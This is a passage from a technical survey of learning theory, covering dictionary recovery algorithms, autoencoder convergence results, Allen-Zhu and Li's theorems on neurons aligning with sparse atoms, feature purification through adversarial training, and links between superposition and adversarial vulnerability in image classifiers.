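A more direct method works for complete dictionaries, where D = d and the atoms are linearly independent. For each atom Mᵢ, some vector w is perpendicular to all the other atoms, so its inner product with an input is a multiple of zᵢ, which is zero for most inputs. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, therefore look for a w whose inner products with the data have the smallest sum of absolute values. To exclude w = 0, they require ⟨w, r⟩ = 1, where r is one input or the sum of two. Standard software solves this linear program exactly, and repeating it with different r yields all the atoms.

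The method recovers the dictionary exactly from about d² log² d noiseless inputs when k is at most about √d. Spielman and colleagues prove that algorithms of this type fail once k reaches the order of √(d log d). They also show that, for random sparse codes, about d log d inputs determine a complete dictionary, far fewer than the classical uniqueness theorems require. These results do not carry over to incoherent overcomplete dictionaries, because the D − 1 atoms other than the one being recovered generally span the whole space, so no nonzero w is perpendicular to all of them.

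*Dictionary Learning and Tensor Decomposition via the Sum-of-Squares Method* (Barak, Kelner and Steurer, 2014) gives an algorithm for overcomplete dictionaries that doesn't assume incoherence and allows a small constant fraction of all atoms to be active at once. If u is an atom, ⟨x, u⟩ is usually small and occasionally large, so a high power of it has a larger average than it would for other directions. Finding the directions that maximise such a polynomial is hard in general, so the sum-of-squares method solves large convex problems instead. Barak and colleagues describe their algorithm as efficient only in an asymptotic sense. It reaches any fixed accuracy, but its running time grows steeply as the accuracy improves. Arora and colleagues object that a useful dictionary needs an error of about 1/k, which would take exponential time. The algorithm's output could still serve as a starting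 point for a local method, as Barak and colleagues suggest.

### Autoencoders trained on sparse data

An autoencoder also decodes and reconstructs, but it learns by gradient descent on a single loss. The early theorems concern networks whose encoder and decoder share their weights,

ẑ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b), x̂ = Wẑ,

with one latent per atom and the plain squared error as the loss. The columns of W play the part of M̂, and the encoder replaces the thresholding step.

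Rangamani, Mukherjee and colleagues (2017), in *Sparse coding and autoencoders*, studied this network on data with nonnegative codes. They proved that if W is close enough to M, then with high probability the latents that switch on are exactly those of the active atoms. They also proved that the average gradient is nearly zero throughout a ball around M with a radius below 1/k². This is weaker than proving recovery, because a nearly zero gradient doesn't by itself move the weights towards M. Their simulations suggested a local minimum near M, but the paper has no proof of where training leads.

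Nguyen, Wong and Hegde (2018) proved in *Autoencoders Learn Generative Linear Models* that if every column starts within a small constant times 1/log d of its atom, gradient descent approaches M geometrically until a small error remains. The proof assumes unlimited data, columns rescaled to length one after each step, and a simpler approximation in place of the true gradient.

With ReLU latents, the bias b has to be negative enough to keep interference from switching on the wrong latents, but a negative bias also makes the active coefficients too small, which distorts the gradient. Nguyen and colleagues found no fixed bias for which their proof worked, so they shrink b by a constant factor at every step, as W improves and the interference falls. Their proof for ReLU latents also requires k to be at most on the order of log² d.

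In a small experiment, Nguyen and colleagues trained an autoencoder with ten ReLU latents on 10,000 points from ten clusters in 784 dimensions, which corresponds to k = 1. They started from a perturbed copy of the true dictionary, from the data's principal components, or from random weights. With little noise, the reconstruction loss became low even from random weights. But neither the random start nor the principal components led to the true dictionary. Even in this simple case, low reconstruction error did not mean that the autoencoder had found the atoms.

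### The warm start and what it leaves open

For d = 10,000, a start within 1/log d means a distance of about 0.11 from the right atom, or a cosine of 0.994 with it, even if the hidden constant is 1. The best of 10,000 random directions reaches a cosine of only about 0.04. The earlier theorem in *Learning Sparsely Used Overcomplete Dictionaries via Alternating Minimization* (2013) requires an even closer start, within the order of 1/k².

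Ruetz and Schnass (2023), in *Convergence of alternating minimisation algorithms for dictionary learning*, relax the requirement for MOD and a related method, and they allow some atoms to occur much more often than others. The starting columns may be almost perpendicular to the true atoms, provided that each is clearly more correlated with one atom than with the rest and no two match the same atom. Random columns are still unlikely to meet this condition. The condition reflects a real limitation of the methods, since Ruetz and Schnass point out that both converge to a wrong answer from some incoherent starting dictionaries.

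Chatterji and Bartlett (2017), in *Alternating minimization for dictionary learning*, originally claimed that the method converges from a random start. They later withdrew the claim as an error and assumed instead that the starting dictionary is close to the true one.

Experiments with random starts give mixed results. Arora and colleagues say that random starts often work and list the reason as an open question. In an experiment with 100 hidden concepts in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, a classical algorithm needed about 50 rounds from a random dictionary to reach the accuracy it reached in five rounds from a TopK autoencoder's decoder. *Iterative Atom Refinement* (Christie, Moscoso and colleagues, 2026) reports that standard MOD usually fails from random starts, but that a version that takes only one decoding step before each update quickly finds most atoms.

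Christie and colleagues also prove that a simpler algorithm, which looks for one atom at a time, recovers the dictionary from random starts. It selects the inputs most correlated with a random direction, averages them to get a new direction, and repeats. A small initial advantage for one atom grows until that atom dominates, and about D log D restarts find all the atoms. The proof requires orthogonal atoms, coefficients equal to 0 or 1, and a data set that contains every possible support exactly once. In simulations the algorithm also recovered overcomplete dictionaries.

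Neural networks normally start from random weights, so the local theorems do not cover their training. The algorithms also have many parts that ordinary training lacks, such as a cut-off set from the smallest coefficient or a bias that shrinks on schedule. Most importantly, they use the reconstruction error to correct the dictionary. A classifier's loss has no such term, so whatever moves its weights towards individual atoms has to come from the labels.

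## How gradient descent aligns single neurons with single atoms

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that training on labels alone can move neurons towards atoms in a two-layer network that starts from random weights. A slight excess in a neuron's initial overlap with one atom determines which atom it aligns with, and this selection happens while the network still classifies no better than chance.

### The set-up of the 2020 theorem

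The theorem assumes the orthogonal dictionary (D = d) and independent coefficients described in the first section. Allen-Zhu and Li say their results extend to incoherent dictionaries, but they prefer the orthogonal case because it rules out overlap between atoms as an explanation for anything they find in the weights.

The coefficients are also symmetric around zero, and k is at most d^0.499. A coefficient has size about 1/√k with probability of order k/d, and it reaches the maximum size of 1 with probability of order 1/d. For d = 10,000 and k = 50, a typical input has about fifty coefficients near 0.14 and perhaps one of size 1. The rare coefficients of size 1 drive the first phase of training.

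The label is y = sign(⟨u, z⟩), where every entry of the fixed vector u has size of order one, so all atoms affect the label about equally. Without noise, a linear classifier could compute this label. But if the noise is about as long as the signal, its small contributions along all d atoms add up to an error as large as ⟨u, z⟩ in a linear classifier. An accurate network therefore has to threshold the input's component along each atom separately, which neurons that respond to single atoms can do.

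The network is

f(x) = Σᵢ [ReLU(⟨wᵢ, x⟩ − b) − ReLU(−⟨wᵢ, x⟩ − b)],

with a little random noise inside each ReLU to smooth it. The other conditions are:

- There are m = d^(1+c) neurons, where c is a small positive constant.
- The initial weights are independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation σ, which is one over a polynomial in d.
- The output weights stay at 1 throughout, so only the weights wᵢ learn.
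- All neurons share the threshold b. It starts near σ√(2 log d) and rises by a fixed small amount at every step until it is slightly below 1/√k.
- Gradient descent minimises the logistic loss plus a form of weight decay, on a number of examples polynomial in d.

Allen-Zhu and Li raise the threshold by hand. They say that gradient descent would raise a trainable threshold if the noise contained large enough spikes along the atoms, but they leave out the proof because it would complicate the paper considerably.

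### What the labels do to one overlap

While the weights are tiny, the network's output is close to zero for every input, and the logistic loss gives all examples nearly the same weight. Take one neuron with weights w, and write vⱼ = ⟨w, Mⱼ⟩ for its overlap with atom j. Because the atoms are orthogonal, a gradient step changes vⱼ by approximately

η · E[y zⱼ · 1(⟨w, x⟩ > b)],

where η is the step size and the last factor is 1 if the input switches the neuron on and 0 otherwise. Weight decay and input noise add terms that the proof shows to be negligible.

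Suppose uⱼ is positive. Inputs with zⱼ = 1 then have the label +1 more often than −1, and inputs with zⱼ = −1 have the label −1 more often, so y zⱼ is positive on average in both cases. How fast vⱼ grows depends on how often such inputs switch the neuron on. The neuron receives

⟨w, x⟩ = vⱼzⱼ + interference,

where the interference comes from the other active atoms and the noise, and has a typical size of about σ.

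With a threshold of zero, the two ReLU terms would combine into the linear function ⟨w, x⟩. All overlaps would then move at a rate of order 1/d, each in the direction of its own uⱼ, and every neuron would drift towards the same sum of all the atoms, Mu. (A weak form of this drift survives the threshold and makes up the dense mixture, which matters for robustness.)

When the threshold b is high, the growth of vⱼ depends on how it compares with b. If vⱼ is clearly above b, nearly every input with zⱼ = 1 switches the neuron on and almost none with zⱼ = −1 does, so vⱼ still grows at a rate of order 1/d. If vⱼ is clearly below b, an input with zⱼ = 1 switches the neuron on only when interference is unusually large, so vⱼ hardly moves.

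A winning overlap therefore grows at a roughly constant rate in this phase. The atoms separate because the threshold also rises, by Cη/d per step, where the constant C is small enough that a winning overlap gains at least about 20Cη/d per step until it is far above the threshold. Overlaps that start below the threshold gain much less than Cη/d per step and fall further behind it. The proof does not show that a winning overlap grows in proportion to its size, and such growth alone would not separate the atoms, because it would multiply all of a neuron's overlaps by the same factor.

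The rising threshold also nearly stops the growth of the losing overlaps. Most overlaps stay near their initial values, so the interference stays near σ while the threshold b becomes many times larger. Eventually a neuron switches on almost only when one of its winning atoms is active, which happens in a fraction of order k/d of the inputs. Up to logarithmic factors, the other overlaps then grow at most k/d times as fast as the winning overlap.

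The sign of the initial overlap matters too. If uⱼ is positive and vⱼ is large but negative, the neuron switches on when zⱼ = −1. The label is then usually −1, so y zⱼ is again positive, and training pushes vⱼ up towards zero. Since the output weights cannot change sign, a neuron can align with an atom only if its overlap starts with the same sign as uⱼ.

The first phase lasts about d²σ/(kη) steps. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a winning overlap grows by σd/k in that time, which is 200σ for d = 10,000 and k = 50. The weight vector's initial length was about σ√d = 100σ. If the other overlaps have not changed, the cosine between the neuron and its atom rises from about 0.04 to 0.89. With k = 10 it would reach 0.995, and with k = 100 only 0.71. The ratio of the winning part to the rest is √d/k, so the cosine approaches 1 only if k is well below √d. Accuracy remains around 50 per cent because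 the weights are still tiny.

### The lottery at initialisation

Allen-Zhu and Li compare the initial weights to lottery tickets. A neuron's d initial overlaps are independent Gaussian numbers with standard deviation σ, and the largest of their squares is usually close to 2σ² log d. The proof looks for neurons slightly above this level. It uses two lines, 2.01σ² log d and 2.02σ² log d, and shows that:

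- most neurons have no squared overlap above 2σ² log d;
- only a small fraction have one above 2.01σ² log d;
- a smaller fraction, still at least one over a small power of d, have exactly one above 2.02σ² log d and all others below 2.01σ² log d.

The neurons in the last group are sure winners, provided that the sign is right.

The number of neurons must slightly exceed d for every atom to have such a winning neuron. A given squared overlap exceeds (2 + 2ε)σ² log d with probability about d^−(1+ε), ignoring logarithmic factors. With d^(1+c) neurons, about d^(c−ε) of them exceed this threshold for any given atom, and this number grows with d if c > ε. The upper threshold, with coefficient 2.02, corresponds to ε = 0.01.

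At d = 10,000 the two lines are at overlaps of 4.30σ and 4.31σ. A direct calculation with Gaussian probabilities gives the following shares:

| Initial overlaps of a neuron at d = 10,000 | Share of neurons |
|---|---|
| None above 4.30σ | 84% |
| One above 4.31σ, all others below 4.30σ | 14% |
| Two or more above 4.30σ | 1.3% |
| One between 4.30σ and 4.31σ, all others below | 0.7% |

Half of the neurons in the second row have the wrong sign, so about 7 per cent are sure winners. With d^1.01 (about 11,000) neurons, only about 7 per cent of the atoms would have a sure winner. Covering all 10,000 atoms would take roughly 1.4 million neurons.

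The larger difficulty is that the interference, of size σ, is 100 times the gap of 0.01σ. If the threshold is midway between the lines and we treat the interference as Gaussian with standard deviation σ, an atom at 4.31σ grows at 50.2 per cent of the full rate and one at 4.30σ at 49.8 per cent. An atom at 3.3σ still grows at about 16 per cent, and a typical neuron has about five atoms with the right sign above that level. In a network of this size, several atoms could therefore grow together in one neuron, and the proof's clean division into winners and losers doesn't apply.

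The division becomes sharp only in the limit, because the lines are proportional to √(log d) and the interference is not. The gap between them reaches σ when d has about 35,000 digits. Alignment does not necessarily need such dimensions. Allen-Zhu and Li also illustrate the lottery in AlexNet, an image classifier, trained on the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 data set, but the theorem gives no quantitative results for networks of that size.

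### What the trained neurons contain

In the second phase the weights become large enough to affect the output, and the error begins to fall. The proof has to show that neurons keep the atoms they have won even though the examples no longer have equal weight in the loss. It does so from about d^1.01/η steps until d^(log d)/η steps, a time longer than any polynomial in d. Throughout that period, every neuron has the form

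wᵢ = (a sum over a few atoms with possibly large coefficients) + (small components along all the others).

The first sum contains at most a constant number of atoms, and the initial weights alone determine which ones. For at least order d neurons, it contains exactly one atom, with a coefficient above one over a very small power of d. Each small component is below k/d^(1−c′), where c′ is at most 0.001.

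The trained weights are on the whole nearly perpendicular to the initial ones, so the network is well outside the kernel regime. This is neuron-level recovery in the sense defined earlier, with two qualifications. It covers all the atoms but only order d of the d^(1+c) neurons, a fraction that shrinks as d grows. The bound on the number of atoms per neuron is also loose. The proof uses the constant 20/c, which is 2,000 for c = 0.01, but at d = 10,000 fewer than one neuron in a thousand starts with three or more overlaps above the lower line.

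### Neurons that win two atoms

The first-phase calculation treats each overlap separately. So if a neuron initially overlaps two atoms by more than the threshold, both with the right sign, both overlaps grow and the neuron ends up responding to either atom. In the table above, about one in twelve of the neurons with any overlap above 4.30σ has at least two such overlaps.

The labels create little pressure to undo this. A neuron with weights near u₁M₁ + u₂M₂ pushes the output in the right direction whichever of its two atoms is active. Its response does not reveal which atom was present, but the classification task does not require that information. When k = 50 of 10,000 atoms are active, two given atoms occur together in only about 25 of every million inputs, so the network rarely has to handle both at once.

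Interpretability researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features, and often explain this by superposition. Lecomte et al. show in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that polysemantic neurons can also arise when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own. Random initialisation sometimes assigns several features to the same neuron, and training then strengthens the overlap. They call this incidental polysemanticity and trace it to regularisation and noise in the neurons' activity, among other causes.

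Adding neurons reduces such collisions only slowly. Suppose each of D features is assigned to whichever of m neurons matches it best at the start. Any two features then share a neuron with probability 1/m, which gives about D²/(2m) colliding pairs. For 10,000 features and 10,000 neurons, that is about 5,000 pairs. Ten times as many neurons still leave about 500, and bringing the expected number down to one would take 50 million neurons. Collisions matter less in Allen-Zhu and Li's proof because several neurons can be matched to the same atom, so an atom that shares one neuron with another atom can still have a second neuron to itself.

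Finding a neuron that responds to two features therefore does not show that the network has too few neurons to give each feature its own. Shi and colleagues point out that labeling neurons does not establish how many features a layer stores or how their directions are arranged. Evidence for superposition must show that the layer has more recoverable features than neurons.

### The same competition with Gaussian inputs

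A related group of theorems removes the sparse code altogether. The inputs are standard Gaussian vectors, so they contain no dictionary to find. The hidden directions exist only in the labels, which are

f*(x) = a₁g(⟨s₁, x⟩) + … + a_r g(⟨s_r, x⟩)

for r orthonormal directions s₁, …, s_r, positive strengths aⱼ and a fixed function g. Theorists call this an orthogonal multi-index model. Recovery again means that individual neurons align with individual directions.

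For Gaussian inputs, g splits into polynomial parts of degree 0, 1, 2 and so on, known as its Hermite expansion. If all the strengths are equal and a neuron has cosines c₁, …, c_r with the hidden directions, the degree-n part attracts it towards larger values of

c₁ⁿ + … + c_rⁿ.

For n = 1, this sum is largest when the neuron points equally towards all the directions. For n = 2, it is the same for every neuron in the space they span. The sum can favour a single direction only when n is greater than 2. For n = 4, it is 1 for a neuron aligned with one direction and 1/r for a neuron spread evenly over all r directions.

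Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, study functions g that are even and have no degree-2 part. When g is the degree-4 Hermite polynomial, the squared cosine q between a neuron and a direction of strength a initially follows

dq/dt ≈ 8aq², so q(t) ≈ 1/(1/q(0) − 8at).

This growth is faster than proportional, so a small lead becomes decisive without any threshold. Let two squared cosines start at 0.0011 and 0.0010 with equal strengths. By the time the formula sends the first one to infinity, the second has only reached 0.011. (The formula stops being accurate before then, but the real squared cosine also rises abruptly to nearly 1.)

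Once a neuron has fitted a direction, that part of the error disappears from the loss and no longer attracts other neurons. When g has degree 4, the neuron and direction with the largest initial aq therefore pair first, followed by the neuron and direction with the largest initial aq among those remaining, and so on. Unpaired neurons stay tiny. About r log r neurons are enough to recover all r directions.

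Ren and colleagues tie each neuron's output weight to the length of its weight vector, so both layers learn together, without a threshold raised by hand or fixed output weights. Training uses the ordinary squared error and a fresh example at each step. Their analysis also allows the strengths to differ greatly. An earlier analysis of training the layers separately needed the number of neurons to grow as r to a power of order 1/a_min, where a_min is the smallest strength. But the new theorem still requires very small initial weights and lets r grow only as a small power of d. When the lowest degree is 4, it uses about d³ examples times a polynomial in r.

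Excluding low degrees changes the training dynamics, because an ordinary ReLU has a degree-1 part that pulls all neurons towards the same average direction. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (2026) analyses a network of two such neurons learning a target with two directions. From small initial weights, the neurons first collapse together and later split apart. In such a network, early movement away from the random weights does not show that the neurons are finding separate features.

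Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Orthogonal Multi-Index Models Beyond Small Initialization*, allow a degree-2 part and start from weight vectors of length about 1. The network's output then matters from the beginning, so the neurons influence one another through the error they share. Learning goes through three stages:

1. The degree-0 part fixes the total squared length of the weights.
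2. The degree-2 part moves this total into the space spanned by the hidden directions. It multiplies all of a neuron's components in that space by nearly the same factor, so the neuron's direction within the space hardly changes.
3. The higher degrees align some neurons with individual directions, starting with those that had the best initial match. These neurons then grow while the others shrink.

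Zhou and colleagues describe the second and third stages as competition for a limited total. Let p be the share that is gaining and q the share that is losing. Both have the same basic growth rate, but p has an additional advantage κ(1 − p), so

d/dt log(q/p) = −κ(1 − p).

The losing share falls relative to the winning share even when their sum is constant. When the initial weights are small, the sum is not limited in this way early in training, and each neuron's alignment grows almost independently of the others.

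Zhou and colleagues removed the assumption of small weights but added other restrictions. Their theorem needs equal strengths, an even g and at least d³ neurons, which is 10¹² for d = 10,000. It covers continuous gradient descent with weight decay and a temporary change of step size for some neurons. The number of directions, r, must lie roughly between log² d and log³ d, and further logarithmic factors rule out every r above 1 at d = 10,000. In their experiment, plain gradient descent went through the same stages with 100 dimensions, 20 directions and only 250 neurons, which suggests that the mechanism works under weaker conditions than the proof requires.

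## Feature purification: what adversarial training changes in the weights

In Allen-Zhu and Li's network, clean training leaves each neuron with small components along nearly all the atoms it has not won. Together these components form the dense mixture, which hardly matters for ordinary inputs but exposes the network to adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has changed slightly so that the network misclassifies them. Adversarial training trains the network on such inputs with their correct labels. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that this can make their network robust while changing the weights only a little, a process they call feature purification.

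### How the dense mixture forms

The label is y = sign(⟨u, z⟩), and the direction that matters here is Mu, the sum of all the atoms weighted by u. Ignoring noise and weight decay, one gradient step of size η changes a neuron's inner product with Mu by

η · E[ℓ′ · 1(|⟨w, x⟩| > b) · y⟨u, z⟩].

The factor ℓ′ lies between 0 and 1 and is largest for examples the network gets badly wrong. The second factor is 1 if the neuron or its mirror image is on, and 0 otherwise. Since y is the sign of ⟨u, z⟩, the last factor equals |⟨u, z⟩|. All three factors are nonnegative, so the loss pushes every neuron towards Mu at every step, whichever atom the neuron has won.

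The push is weak because, as in the previous section, a neuron that has won Mⱼ is on in only about k/d of the inputs, and its other overlaps grow about k/d times as fast as the winning one. After rescaling, the neuron becomes

w ≈ uⱼMⱼ + (k/d) · Σ_{i≠j} uᵢMᵢ.

The proof also bounds the average of the small components from below, up to a small power of d, so the mixture does form.

The mixture forms because gradient descent adds any direction that correlates with the label near the current weights, even one such as Mu that classifies noisy inputs poorly on its own. Allen-Zhu and Li say this would happen even if every neuron started exactly on its atom. Overlap between atoms cannot be the cause, because the atoms are orthogonal. The task does not require the mixture either, since a network without it also minimises the loss on clean data.

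### A worked example

Suppose that d = 10⁶, k = d^0.36 ≈ 145, and all unspecified constants, including the entries of u, are 1. Suppose also that one neuron responds to each atom, every active coefficient has size 1/√k ≈ 0.083, and the threshold is half of that. The sum ⟨u, z⟩ then has a typical size of 1, and the network's output is about half as large because each ReLU subtracts the threshold.

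The mixture in each neuron has a million components of size k/d = 0.00014. Its length is k/√d = 0.145, so the neuron still has a cosine of 0.99 with its atom. On clean data, the mixture adds (k/d)⟨u, z⟩, or about 0.00014, to the neuron's input, and the active atom adds nearly 600 times as much. Over all 145 active neurons, the mixture adds about 0.02 to the output in the direction of the correct label, so gradient descent on clean data has no tendency to remove it.

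Now let an attacker add the perturbation

δ = −yτ · Mu/‖Mu‖, with τ = 1/√k = 0.083.

The perturbation changes each of the million coefficients by only 0.00008, but the mixture has a component along every atom, so the changes add up to a shift of τ × k/√d = 0.012 in each neuron's input. All 145 active neurons shift in the same direction, whether their coefficients are positive or negative. This moves the output by 145 × 0.012, about 1.7, against the correct label, which flips the prediction because the clean output was about 0.5. The inactive neurons also shift by 0.012, but this is well below the threshold of 0.042, so they stay off.

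Without the mixture, the same perturbation shifts each active neuron by 0.00008 and the whole output by about 0.012. The prediction changes only if the output was already close to zero.

A network of pure neurons still has limited robustness, because an attacker can reduce the active coefficients directly. A perturbation of length τ along the k active atoms moves the output by τ√k. The table compares the perturbation lengths that move the output by 1, using this attack for pure neurons and the dense direction Mu for the other two classifiers.

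| Classifier | Length needed | At d = 10⁶, k = 145 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier ⟨Mu, x⟩ | 1/√d | 0.001 |
| Clean-trained neurons, with the mixture | √d/k² | 0.048 |
| Pure neurons | 1/√k | 0.083 |

The mixture makes the network more vulnerable only if the dense attack is shorter than the direct one. This requires √d/k² < 1/√k, or k > d^(1/3), which is 100 in this example. At k = 50, the dense attack would need a length of 0.4 and the direct attack only 0.14.

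Thresholding makes even the clean-trained network far more robust than the linear classifier. Sulam and colleagues prove a related guarantee without assuming that the sparse-coding model generated the data. Their classifier explicitly computes a sparse code for each input and applies a linear rule to that code. A perturbation cannot change the label if, relative to its length, the rule's margin is large enough and the unused atoms are far enough from entering the code. Sulam and colleagues measured this second quantity, the encoder gap, on real data and found positive gaps for handwritten digits and small photographs.

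### What the two theorems prove

Robust accuracy at radius τ is the share of inputs that a network classifies correctly under every perturbation of length up to τ. Allen-Zhu and Li's first theorem uses the previous section's set-up, with k = d^0.36 in its simplest version. They prove that as d grows, clean accuracy approaches 100 per cent, while robust accuracy approaches zero at radii from slightly below 1/√k upwards. The perturbation in the example causes this failure. The result holds with unlimited training data, with weight decay, and even after super-polynomially many training steps, so overfitting cannot explain the lack of robustness.

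The second theorem covers adversarial training that starts from the clean-trained weights, with an attack perturbing the training inputs at each step. One such attack, the fast gradient method, uses the gradient of the network's output with respect to the input to move the input a distance τ in the direction that most reduces y·f(x). After roughly k²/η more steps, the network classifies nearly all inputs correctly under every perturbation up to a length slightly below 1/√k, including kinds of perturbation not used in training. The total squared change in the weights is a vanishing fraction of their total squared length. In the example, the mixture accounts for about 2 per cent of a neuron's squared length, and deleting it would rotate the weight vector by 8 degrees.

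The proof compares the trained network with a hypothetical pure one, whose neurons contain only the few atoms they have won. The pure network's weights are close to those of the clean-trained network, its outputs on clean inputs are nearly the same, and small perturbations barely affect it. If the set of active neurons is fixed for each input, the loss is convex in the neurons' deviations from their pure parts. Gradient descent on perturbed inputs can therefore bring the loss almost as low as the pure network's without moving the weights far.

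Training against the fast gradient method also protects against stronger attacks, because perturbations this small hardly change which neurons are active. The output is therefore nearly linear in the perturbation, and for a linear function the gradient is the most damaging direction.

Neither step of the argument shows that the neurons align exactly with their atoms. The theorem also covers weak attacks, which a network can resist without losing its mixture. For the fast gradient method, Allen-Zhu and Li infer from the network's robustness that the mixture no longer affects the output, but they do not derive the final weights. The most precise result about individual neurons is therefore still the one for clean training.

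Together, the theorems show an advantage for adversarial training only when k lies between about d^(1/3) and d^0.4. The robustness proof fails above the upper limit because it needs k^2.5 to be below roughly d/log d. If the hidden constants are 1, this means k < 88 at d = 10⁶, while the first theorem requires k > 100. No k satisfies both conditions until d reaches about 24 million, so the worked example illustrates the mechanism but is not an instance of the second theorem. Setting k = d^0.36 gives close to the densest code for which the second theorem allows noise with as large a norm as the signal.

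### Transfer between networks

An adversarial example made for one network often fools a separately trained one. The dense mixture offers a simple explanation, because the perturbation −yτMu/‖Mu‖ depends on the dictionary and the labelling rule, but not on the random initial weights or on which neuron learned which atom. Every network trained on the task accumulates the same direction, so the same perturbation fools them all. The theorem uses only two perturbations for the whole data set, one for each label.

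### Why kernels and low-degree polynomials stay vulnerable

In the kernel regime described in the first section, the random features stay fixed, so training cannot purify them. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that no amount of adversarial training helps in this regime. They consider the easiest version of the task, where the atoms are the coordinate axes and there is no noise, so a linear classifier labels every clean input correctly. The attacker may now change each coordinate by up to τ.

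For k = d^c, with a small constant c, and τ = 1/k^100, every function in the kernel's class misclassifies at least about half the inputs under attack. (The main-text theorem has k = 1/d^c, which would mean less than one active atom. The appendix proves the result for positive powers of d, so this is a misprint.) The same lower bound on error applies to polynomials of any constant degree, because the kernel can express them. An adversarially trained network, by contrast, withstands changes of up to about 1/k^1.75 per coordinate.

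The proof pairs each input z with −z, which has the opposite label. Once averaged over small random perturbations, a kernel function behaves like a low-degree polynomial. Some perturbation δ changes such a polynomial so much that, for most inputs z, its value at z + δ depends little on z. The function then has the same sign at z + δ and −z + δ, so it misclassifies at least one of them.

This theorem is informative only in the limit of large d. With the constants in its proof, even for k = 2, d must have more than 100,000 digits before the network provably withstands the attack that defeats the kernel. The linear classifier in the table shows the same kind of weakness as the kernel at a realistic size.

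### The evidence from image classifiers

In 2020, Allen-Zhu and Li looked for purification in two image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, AlexNet and ResNet-34. They expected a neuron's weights after clean training to have a cosine below about 0.2 with their random initial values, but above about 0.8 with their values after further adversarial training. They also expected different neurons' weights to have cosines below about 0.2 with each other. They reported this pattern in both networks. In ResNet-34, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 0 to over 42 per cent and lowered clean accuracy from over 80 to over 65 per cent.

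They studied the ResNet one layer at a time. They first trained the whole network adversarially, then froze the layers below the chosen one and randomised the rest. They trained the unfrozen layers on clean inputs and then on adversarial ones. Clean training left robust accuracy at 0 per cent even when the frozen layers were robust.

The high cosines are limited evidence, since Allen-Zhu and Li stopped the last stage as soon as its accuracy matched that of the first stage. They did this because longer training could change individual neurons too much or even make them swap places. The experiment shows that a small change in the weights can make a network much more robust, but not that the change would stay small if adversarial training continued.

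The loss of clean accuracy is harder to reconcile with the theory. In the theorem, purification removes something useless, so clean accuracy stays near 100 per cent, but in ResNet-34 it fell by about 15 percentage points. Adversarial training from random weights reached 42.3 per cent robust accuracy and 64.3 per cent clean accuracy, compared with 42.2 and 65.5 per cent from clean-trained weights. These similar results suggest that making the network robust reduced its clean accuracy whatever the starting weights.

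Allen-Zhu and Li also tested whether the purified weights resemble a dictionary. They reconstructed images from the first-layer features of an adversarially trained AlexNet, using about 4 per cent of the features on average. Reconstruction from the features of a clean-trained network required a larger share of them. Perturbations that fooled clean-trained networks also required more of the robust features to represent than perturbations that fooled robust networks. Both findings fit the theory, but a set of features can reconstruct images sparsely without being the dictionary that generated them, and nobody knows whether photographs have such a dictionary.

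### Weak features in the data

Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, attribute the vulnerability to dense signals in the data itself. In their model, each image consists of many patches, and each class has two features, both of which are real evidence of the class. The robust feature, like a cat's ears, is strong but appears in few patches. The non-robust feature, like a faint texture, is about as weak as the noise but appears in many patches.

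The network's activation function is cubic near zero, so a feature's influence on a neuron is proportional to the sum of its cubed strengths over the patches. One patch of strength 5 contributes 125, while 500 patches of strength 1 contribute 500, so the network learns the weak feature first. Li and Li prove that standard training mainly learns the weak, non-robust features under these conditions. An attacker can replace a weak feature with that of another class in every patch, using changes too small to hide the strong feature. Adversarial training suppresses the weak features and strengthens the robust ones.

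On this view, training learns new directions and gives up old ones, whereas purification would only trim directions that the network has already learned. The weak features help to classify clean images, so losing them could explain part of the fall in clean accuracy. This explanation depends on Li and Li's assumption that weak features in images outweigh strong ones in the cubed sum. The dense mixture, by contrast, forms even when the data contain no such features.

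### Neurons that hold several atoms

In *Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training*, Xing, Lin and colleagues (2024) keep the sparse-coding model but study the best possible networks instead of how networks change during training. They consider neurons that contain several atoms at similar strength, so their assumptions exclude the small dense mixture. This impurity is closer to the two-atom neurons of the previous section.

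If a neuron holds four atoms and one of them is active, an attacker can also shift the output through the other three. The effect of a perturbation of length ε then grows from about ε√k to about ε√(4k), or from 12ε to 24ε when k = 145. Xing and colleagues show that many networks with such neurons come close to the lowest clean loss, but that in networks close to the lowest adversarial loss, only a vanishing share of neurons hold more than one atom. Adversarial training therefore discourages shared neurons in a way that clean training does not, although the result does not show that gradient descent finds these networks.

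Xing and colleagues also consider pre-training, in which a developer trains a network once and users later fit a new final layer for their own tasks. If the pre-trained neurons are pure, users can get a robust classifier by training the final layer on clean inputs alone. This could save them a lot of time. In one case the paper cites, a small image classifier took one hour to train on clean inputs and 20 hours on adversarial ones. Xing and colleagues extend the analysis to contrastive pre-training, where the pressure to purify comes from pairs of dissimilar inputs.

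### Superposition as the cause

Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that superposition might cause adversarial examples. An attacker can slightly activate many unrelated features, and their overlaps with one target feature add up. The dense mixture adds up in a similar way, but here the overlaps arise because the network represents more features than it has dimensions.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this idea in toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 dimensions. Making the features sparser increased both superposition and the damage that a small perturbation could do, although vulnerability dipped when the network stored features as pairs of opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition, lowering the number of features stored per dimension. But the adversarially trained networks were often more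 robust than their level of superposition predicted, so the amount of superposition does not fully explain robustness even in these toy networks. Gorton and Lewis suspect that the arrangement of the features matters too.

Gorton and Lewis's evidence for real networks is indirect. They trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet18 image classifiers that had received adversarial training of different strengths. At equal sparsity, the autoencoders reconstructed the more robust classifiers' activations better. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. Li and Li's theory suggests another explanation. If adversarial training makes a classifier ignore many weak features, its activations contain fewer features to reconstruct, whether or not the remaining features overlap less.

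Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) give a more exact test in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. Their synthetic inputs contain evidence for several classes, and a linear network has to pass this evidence through fewer dimensions than there are classes. If the encoder is W_enc and the output weights for the source and target classes are w_s and w_t, the best perturbation points along W_encᵀ(w_t − w_s). The perturbations that an iterative attack found had cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97 with this direction.

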